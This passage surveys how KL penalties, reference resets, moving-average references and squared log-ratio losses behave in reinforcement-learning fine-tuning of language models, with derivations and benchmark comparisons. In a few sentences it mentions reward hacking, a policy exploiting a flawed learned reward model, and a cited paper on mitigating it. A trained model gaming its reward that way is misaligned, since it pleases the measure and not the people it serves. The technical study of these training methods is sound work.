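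PPO proposed clipping as an alternative to a KL penalty, but in this analysis they serve different purposes. The penalty determines which policy a round should reach and how hard that policy is to reach, while clipping limits the effect of extreme probability ratios in a finite sample. In the softmax linear case, a strong penalty already keeps the ratios small, so clipping has no further benefit.

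The rule is hard to apply directly because it concerns complete answers, while PPO usually clips the probability ratio of each token. If every token in a 1,000-token answer becomes 1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, well below a clipping limit of 1.2, but the complete answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

### Advice for training runs

Huang and colleagues recommend treating the steps between resets as one local improvement, with a strong penalty and enough steps to nearly reach its target. They contrast this with common practice, in which trainers take one to four gradient steps on a batch and either omit the KL term or set it as they would for a fixed reference. They advise tuning the clipping range, number of steps and batch size together, since the right values all depend on λ.

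The trainer can sample new answers from the current policy at every gradient step instead of reusing one batch for a whole round. The penalty still measures divergence from the policy at the start of the round. The guarantee still holds, because the penalty makes the problem easier whether or not the trainer reuses old data. But taking several steps on each batch can reduce the number of times the model has to generate answers.

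This advice goes well beyond what they have tested. Their full guarantees cover softmax linear policies and one-shot answers. In a network whose features also change during training, a strong penalty may not control the probability ratios in the same way.

### Hard resets in practice

Several training recipes reset the reference, though usually less often than a mirror-descent update would. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek reset the reference for DeepSeekMath when it retrained the reward model, and did so periodically for DeepSeek-R1. ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement-learning runs, also resets the reference periodically.

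ProRL used resets because training stalled. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) says that standard runs stall after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports the same problem and solves it by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimiser, which discards its record of earlier gradients.

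A fixed reference makes such a stall likely, because the pull of the penalty eventually balances the push of the reward. In ProRL's gradient, the penalty contributes the coefficient times

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

for each sampled token. This is zero right after a reset, so the reward can move the policy again.

Lowering the KL coefficient also lets the policy move further, and in theory it can have exactly the same effect as resetting the reference. If each round is solved exactly with coefficient λ, then after i rounds with resets the policy is proportional to the base model times exp(ir/λ), where r is the reward. Keeping the reference fixed and lowering the coefficient to λ/i gives the same optimum. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the two methods using a learned reward model. Lowering the coefficient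 during training did notably better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resets. Resets also did better than using a weaker penalty from the start.

Since the optima are identical, the difference must come from the path the network takes or from rounds that end before they converge. According to the paper, the reset penalty keeps the policy near a region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round, while the weakened penalty doesn't. Taking more gradient steps per reset gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and a "gold" reward that stands in for the true goal, which agrees with the advice to solve each round properly. But like any proximal penalty, resets give no lasting protection against a flawed reward model.

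### A reference that follows gradually

The reference can also trail the policy continuously. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, keep a second set of weights and update it at every step:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\kappa\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\kappa)\,\theta_t$$

Here θ are the policy's weights and κ lies between 0 and 1. The reference weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of θ, and the KL penalty penalizes divergence from the policy with these averaged weights. The reference is on average 1/(1−κ) steps old, which is about 100 steps for κ = 0.99. A hard reset of the reference to the current policy every 200 steps gives the same average age.

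To see what slow following does, look at a single direction in weight space. Let g_t be the gradient of the reward at step t, α the learning rate and f the sensitivity of the policy's probabilities to the weights in that direction. For small changes, Zhang and Ba show that the distance δ between the policy's weights and the reference follows

$$\delta_{t+1}=(\kappa-\alpha\lambda f)\,\delta_t+\alpha g_t$$

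A single gradient moves the weights by αg at once. The penalty then pulls them back while the reference moves towards them. Adding up the pull over all later steps shows how much of the change remains:

$$\frac{\alpha g}{1+\dfrac{\alpha\lambda f}{1-\kappa}}$$

The lasting change depends on λ and κ only through λ/(1−κ), so making the reference follow ten times more slowly has the same lasting effect as multiplying λ by ten. With αλf = 0.01, 91% of each gradient's effect remains at κ = 0.9, 50% at κ = 0.99 and 9% at κ = 0.999. Keeping κ at 0.99 and multiplying λ by ten also leaves 9%.

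The policy then needs more gradients to move a given distance, so noise has more chance to cancel. Every past gradient keeps the same share of its effect regardless of its age, just as the ordinary proximal penalty weights past estimates equally. Each gradient's effect fades completely only at κ = 1, where the reference never moves.

The match with a larger λ is not exact, because a noisy gradient still moves the policy by the full amount before the pull undoes it. In this example, undoing it takes about 50 steps for κ = 0.99 and 91 for κ = 0.999. Hard resets behave similarly over longer periods. If every round reaches its target, each reset adds r/λ to the log-probabilities before rescaling, so doubling the interval between resets halves the speed, as doubling λ would.

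The equation for δ also limits the coefficient. Zhang and Ba find that training is stable only if αλf stays below 1 + κ in the most sensitive direction, and that it oscillates when αλf is above κ. With κ = 0.99, training is smooth when αλf is below 0.99, oscillates between 0.99 and 1.99, and diverges above 1.99. A large λ can therefore require a smaller learning rate. Their derivation assumes that the gradient and the sensitivities barely change over these steps.

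They tested the method by adding it to GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

| Model | Benchmark | GRPO | With EMA reference and top-k KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 50.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 3B base | HotpotQA (search) | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 3B base | 2WikiMultiHopQA (search) | 27.4% | 40.5% |
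| Qwen 3B base | Bamboogle (search) | 12.8% | 34.7% |

Over seven question-answering datasets with a search engine, the average improvement was 35.6%. These scores can't be attributed to the moving reference alone, because the runs also changed how the trainer estimates the KL divergence. The new estimator computes the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens and adds a sampled correction for the rest.

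Zhang and Ba also report gains on mathematics in Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. Pass@N is relevant to coverage because a policy can improve its average score while losing the ability to find rare correct answers. Both the average score and Pass@N improved compared with GRPO, which is consistent with the moving reference preventing some of that loss.

### Training without a KL term

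Several successful recipes have no explicit KL penalty, so one is not necessary for good results. Huang and colleagues name DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open recipes for training reasoning models with only a clipped objective. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that such methods rely on three things to stay stable: clipping, changes to how they normalise rewards, and dynamic sampling, which drops prompts whose sampled answers all score the same.

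Over a limited number of steps, a small learning rate resembles a large λ because it keeps the policy close to where it started and lets many batches contribute before the policy has moved far. But it doesn't correct the imbalance behind coverage collapse. If two answers have the same advantage in reward, one with 30% probability still gets 300 times the push of one with 0.1%. In a real network the answers share weights, so a rare answer can also benefit from updates to similar ones, and the imbalance may be milder.

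Clipping does not always keep PPO's probability ratios within the clipping range, according to experiments that Huang and colleagues cite. Their own guarantee for clipping also includes a KL penalty, and they leave open whether clipping alone can prevent coverage collapse.

Evidence also suggests that removing the KL penalty can do harm. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch using GRPO, with a penalty of 0.04 towards the policy that had generated the batch. Without the penalty, training collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and the error rose as training went on. The paper says the penalty matters because each batch is reused for several passes, during which the policy can drift away from its data. These models were not pretrained, so the result may not carry over to a strong base model. In language models, *Scaling Up RL* found that a KL penalty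 was a stronger and more stable remedy for falling entropy than DAPO's techniques and a change in sampling temperature.

A coefficient of 0.04 is very weak by the standards of the theory. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a typical difference between two answers is about 1. With that difference, an exact update at λ = 0.04 would multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A few small gradient steps come nowhere near that target. The learning rate, the number of steps per batch and the clipping range therefore probably determine most of how fast the policy changes, and the KL term mainly restrains the largest changes. Recipes without the KL term may work because these other limits are tight enough, but a run that takes many steps on each batch needs the term more.

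## Penalty strength when each prompt has few sampled answers

Applying the exact update requires estimating the average of exp(r/λ) from only a few scored answers per prompt (16 or even four in the experiments below). An unlucky sample changes the update more when λ is smaller.

### Fitting the log-ratio

Taking logarithms of the multiplication rule for whole answers gives

$$\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-b^*(x),\qquad b^*(x)=\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}\big]$$

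The trainer can treat this as a regression problem. It samples answers from the old policy and adjusts the new policy π to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\bigg[\Big(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\Big)^2\bigg]$$

This method fits the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one to (r − b)/λ, where b is the baseline. It has no explicit KL term, but a larger λ brings the targets closer to zero, which keeps the policy closer to the old one. The samples come from the old policy, but the loss needs no correction for that, so a trainer can take many gradient steps on one batch without the probability ratios that PPO multiplies into its gradient.

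Moonshot AI used this loss to train its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2, with the mean reward of the sampled answers as the baseline. Xu and colleagues compare this "mean version" with a "normaliser version", which estimates b* from the samples. Since b* is the soft maximum λ ln Z from the derivation of the update, the two baselines agree only when λ is large.

### Why a small coefficient magnifies the noise

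Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and let p be the pass rate, the old policy's probability of answering correctly. The mean reward of n answers then has variance p(1−p)/n. The loss divides it by λ, so in the target log-ratio the variance becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda^2 n}$$

With a pass rate of 50% and 16 answers, the typical error is 0.125 at λ = 1, which changes a target probability by about 13%. At λ = 0.05, the error is 2.5, which changes the probability by a factor of about 12.

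An error in the baseline shifts the targets of all answers to a prompt equally. In an ordinary policy-gradient method, this shift adds noise but doesn't change the gradient on average. Here it changes the solution, because the new probabilities must still sum to one, so the log-ratios can't all rise together.

The analysis by Xu and colleagues contains another term of the same order. Even with a perfect baseline, a policy fitted to n answers may be wrong about the others. Their bound on the squared error of the log-ratios includes

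$$\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\lambda^2 n}$$

up to a constant, where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent (assumed finite) and δ is the permitted probability of failure. To keep this term the same after halving λ, a trainer needs four times as many answers.

That is what it takes to make each update accurate. If errors cancel across updates, halving λ requires only twice as many answers per update, and the total number of answers stays the same because the policy needs half as many updates to become equally sharp.

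### The hidden penalty in the mean version

Even with unlimited samples, the mean version doesn't reach the exact update. Its targets average to zero under the old policy. The average log-ratio is −KL(π_t ‖ π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the old one. Separating the average from the deviations around it splits the loss in two, as Huang and colleagues show:

$$\text{loss}=\text{MSE}(\pi)+\lambda^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)^2$$

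The first term is the mean squared error of the centred log-ratios, and only the exact update makes it zero. The second term pulls the policy back towards the old policy.

Xu and colleagues express this pull as an addition to the original objective. They prove that the policy minimising the loss also maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-w\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\sum_y\pi_t(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-1\Big)^2$$

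The χ² (chi-squared) divergence grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it restrains large increases much more than KL does. Averaging the optimality condition over the old policy gives its weight, w = (λ/2) KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), which depends on how far the update moves the policy and is not chosen by the trainer. For correct-or-incorrect rewards, w tends to p(1−p)/2 as λ goes to zero. A small λ therefore removes the KL penalty but leaves the hidden χ² penalty in place.

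This weight is lower for hard prompts, at about 0.024 for a pass rate of 5% compared with 0.125 for 50%. The updates are still more conservative on hard prompts, because a rare correct answer needs a much larger increase in probability. If the update raises the pass rate from p to P, the χ² divergence is (P−p)²/(p(1−p)), so the penalty is about (P−p)²/2. For each unit of probability added to P, the expected reward rises by one unit and the penalty rises by about P−p. Near P = 1, the net gain per unit is therefore only about p, which is a twentieth of the added reward when the pass rate starts at 5%.

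### A prompt with a 5% pass rate

With small λ, one ideal update reduces the probability of a wrong answer by these factors:

$$\text{mean version: } e^{-p/\lambda}\qquad\qquad \text{exact normaliser: } \frac{1}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\lambda}}$$

The second formula holds for any λ, but the first is only a limit. At λ = 0.1 it implies that the update removes 39% of the failures, whereas the full solution removes 54%. Solving the equations for a pass rate of 5% gives:

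| λ | Pass rate after one update, exact normaliser | Pass rate after one update, mean version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 57% |
| 0.05 | above 99.99% | 74% |
| 0.01 | above 99.99% | 99.4% |

At λ = 1 the hidden penalty hardly matters. At λ = 0.1 it slows learning considerably on this prompt, but not on a prompt with a 50% pass rate, where the mean version still reaches 99.7% in a single update.

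With few answers the comparison reverses. Xu and colleagues compute each answer's baseline from the other answers in its group, so that its own reward doesn't affect it. With 16 answers and λ = 0.05, the target log-ratio for a wrong answer depends on how many of the other 15 are correct:

| Correct among the other 15 | Probability | Target, normaliser version | Target, mean version |
|---|---|---|---|
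| 0 | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | −17.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 13% | −18.0 | −2.7 |
| With the true average instead of a sample | | −17.0 | −1.0 |

In the normaliser version, the target is to make wrong answers 30 million times less likely if the sample contains one correct answer, and to leave their probability unchanged if it contains none. The target's typical error is 11.6, compared with 1.1 in the mean version.

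The mean version also has an error, because its target log-ratio for correct answers is 19 but its ideal solution reaches only 2.7, since the total probability of those answers can't exceed one. Including this mismatch, its mean squared error is about 15, still far below the normaliser version's 134. In simulations at λ = 0.05 with pass rates from 1% to 20%, Xu and colleagues likewise found a much larger error for the normaliser version when both the pass rate and the number of answers were small.

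The normaliser version becomes accurate once n is well above 1/p, which is 20 here. Its squared error is then about (1−p)/(pn), regardless of λ. On easy prompts, it is less noisy than the mean version. With a pass rate of 50%, 16 answers and λ = 0.05, the typical error is about 0.3 for the normaliser version and 2.6 for the mean version. The argument for the mean version therefore depends on hard prompts, which are common early in training.

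For the mean version, Xu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, scaling λ with each prompt's pass rate p. The ideal speed and their estimate of the error at larger sample sizes both depend on p/λ, so making λ proportional to p would keep both roughly constant across prompts. A trainer would have to estimate p from the same few answers, and at a pass rate of 5%, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 44% of the time. Such a group provides no learning signal anyway, because all its rewards are equal.

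### Coefficients compared on AIME

Xu and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on mathematics problems. Each round used 512 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, and the trainer then took 16 gradient steps, each on 32 of the prompts. The smaller model trained for 495 rounds and the larger for 300. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with 32 attempts at each problem. Scores are average percentages of correct answers:

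| Model | Method | λ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | mean version | 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| 7B | mean version | 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| 7B | mean version | 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| 7B | GRPO | none | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| 7B | fresh answers at every step | none | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| 30B | mean version | 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
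| 30B | mean version | 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |
| 30B | GRPO | none | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |

The 7B scores show no trend in λ. The middle coefficient did worst, and the other two tied on average, each doing better on a different year's problems. AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one more problem in every attempt raises the two-year average by 1.7 points. The gap between the best and worst 7B settings is little more than one problem, and the gap between the two 30B settings is less than one. The table gives one score per setting and no margin of error, so these differences could easily be chance.

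The scores show that the mean version worked over a fourfold range of λ on one model and a tenfold range on the other. The best value may be even larger than those tested, because on both models the largest coefficient did at least as well as any other.

There is also a reason to expect flat results. In the experiments, correct answers earned +1 and incorrect ones −1, which doubles the difference in reward and makes λ = 0.01 equivalent to 0.005 in the calculations above. The loss also included a factor of λ so that the size of the gradients would not change much with the coefficient. The push on a sampled answer is then proportional to

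$$(r-b)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the magnitude of r − b is about 1. If the log-ratio of an answer has moved by 5, the second term is 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 at the three 7B settings. The three runs may have used nearly the same algorithm, with the learning rate and the number of steps limiting how far the policy moved. In the 30B run with λ = 0.1, the second term would be 0.5. If log-ratios moved that far, the penalty had a real effect only in that run.

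The large advantage over GRPO is not evidence about λ either. A plain policy gradient that sampled new answers for every gradient step scored 18.49 on the 7B model, close to the mean version. This suggests that GRPO scored lower mostly because it took 16 steps on answers from one old policy. On the 30B model, GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of the whole answer, averaged 43.96, practically the same as the best mean version. The practical benefit of tolerating old answers was speed, since generating them in large batches made training about 4.5 times as fast per token as generating new ones for each step.

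The normaliser version was highly unstable on the 7B model, and training could collapse even with a much larger λ. Noise on hard prompts is one likely cause. Another is that this version mostly pushes wrong answers down, which doesn't by itself move probability to correct ones. Suppose a group has one correct answer out of 16, with 0-or-1 rewards and λ = 0.05. At the start of a round, both versions push the correct answer up with strength 1. The mean version pushes each of the 15 wrong answers down with strength 0.07, for a total of 1, while the normaliser version pushes each down with strength 0.86, for a total of 13. The recorded log-ratios are consistent with this explanation, since the largest decreases were weaker in the mean version, and they grew as accuracy improved.

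### A stronger penalty or more answers

The hidden penalty stabilises training, but it also gives each round the wrong target policy. Huang and colleagues work out how large λ must be for the mean version to still come within Δ of the best expected reward. They use the same softmax linear model as for gradient ascent, with coverage C and the constant B that bounds the rewards.

The mean baseline adds an error on the order of B⁶/λ⁴ to the MSE. Apart from logarithms, the MSE that each round can tolerate is proportional to Δ²/C. The first is no larger than the second if

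$$\lambda\;\gtrsim\;\frac{C^{1/4}B^{3/2}}{\sqrt{\Delta}}$$

The step size η = 1/λ thus must shrink in proportion to √Δ. With C = 100, B = 1 and Δ = 0.05, λ is about 14, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 1 for gradient ascent on the explicit KL objective. Halving Δ raises λ by 41% and multiplies the number of rounds by 2.8.

The normaliser version can keep λ at about B, but needs on the order of 1/Δ answers per prompt to estimate its baseline. The mean version needs only one answer besides the one it fits. This is compatible with the earlier emphasis on n because Xu and colleagues consider one prompt in isolation. In the linear model, all prompts share the same weights, and a sample mean is right on average, so its errors cancel over many prompts. The estimated normaliser is the logarithm of a sample average, so it is too low on average, and more prompts don't remove this bias.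 In the example with a 5% pass rate, 15 other answers and λ = 0.05, the true b* is 0.85 and the average estimate is 0.47.

A third method avoids the baseline by sampling two answers to each prompt and fitting the difference between their log-ratios to the difference between their rewards, so that b* cancels. Huang and colleagues analyse a version of REBEL, an existing algorithm of this kind, that draws both answers from the latest policy. This version has no bias and can use λ = 2B/ln(2C), whatever the gap.

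| Method | λ as Δ shrinks | Answers per prompt | Gradient steps if Δ halves | Total answers if Δ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | grows as 1/√Δ | 2 | 11 times | 11 times |
| Estimated normaliser | constant | grows as 1/Δ | 8 times | 16 times |
| Pairs | constant | 2 | 8 times | 8 times |

The pairs look best in this table, although at a pass rate of 5% fewer than one pair in ten contains both a correct and an incorrect answer. Huang and colleagues did not test any of the three losses experimentally. Their result also doesn't explain why Kimi-style training works at the coefficients in use. The mean version did well on AIME with λ between 0.005 and 0.1, at least a hundred times smaller than the value in the example. The theory requires each round to come close to its target, but the AIME runs took 16 small steps towards targets that were too far away to reach. With so few steps,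 the bias in the target may matter little.

### Coefficients on stale samples

Large training systems often generate answers with a copy of the model that is many gradient steps old. The squared loss suits this setup because the old copy can be both the source of the samples and the reference. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, tested how old the copy can be. Their method, OAPL, uses an estimated normaliser as its baseline. On competition mathematics, OAPL with a copy refreshed every 50 steps did better than GRPO trained on answers from a copy at most one step old. Training was also stable when the copy was refreshed every 100 steps. On programming problems, with about 400 steps between refreshes, OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, an open model trained with a form of GRPO, while using about 200,000 generated answers instead of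 650,000.

This stability seems to conflict with the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw, but OAPL has two coefficients, one in the baseline and one on the log-ratio. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that the baseline coefficient was much larger in practice. A large baseline coefficient brings the estimated normaliser close to the mean reward, so OAPL as trained resembles the mean version.

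They also show why a single small coefficient is risky. OAPL's baseline includes the answer's own reward, so within each group the probability ratios implied by the targets average exactly 1, as they should. But an answer's target depends on which other answers are in its group, and the policy can only fit the average of these targets. The ratios implied by the averaged targets average less than 1, so the fit has to raise them to make the probabilities sum to one, and it raises the largest ones most. The policy that minimizes the loss is therefore more extreme than the one the exponential rule would give for the same targets, and small errors in the rewards can change it drastically. To fix this, they use the mean reward minus λ as the baseline, which adds 1 to every target log-ratio compared with the plain mean. The implied ratios then average more than 1, so the fit has to lower them, especially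 the largest ones.

To test it, they trained Qwen3-8B with four answers per prompt, sampled from a copy of the model 32 steps old, at λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, a much wider range than in the AIME comparison. Training with the shifted mean remained stable at all three values. With the estimated normaliser, the smaller coefficients made entropy fall quickly and lowered accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. When the copy was 128 or 256 steps old, training with the shifted mean was again more stable and reached higher accuracy, while training with the estimated normaliser either lost entropy or became erratic.

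Stale samples make λ harder to choose. If the reference moves only at each refresh, refreshing every 256 steps instead of every 32 gives a run of fixed length an eighth as many rounds. λ must then be an eighth as large for the policy to be able to move as far, which makes the noise in each target eight times as large unless the trainer samples more answers. Sakhi and colleagues likewise say that when the lag is large, the coefficient must be small for the policy to learn at all.

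Their experiment fairly tests the single-coefficient loss, but not OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it, because the comparison used the same λ in both places. It also doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting λ from the baseline, which adds about λ/2 to the weight of the hidden χ² penalty. At λ = 0.001 that is 0.0005, compared with the 0.024 that the plain mean already provides at a pass rate of 5%. Most of the stability at small λ therefore probably came from using the mean reward rather than from subtracting λ, but they didn't run the plain mean to check. The results appear only as training curves, where the ranking of the two baselines is clearer than the ranking of the coefficients.
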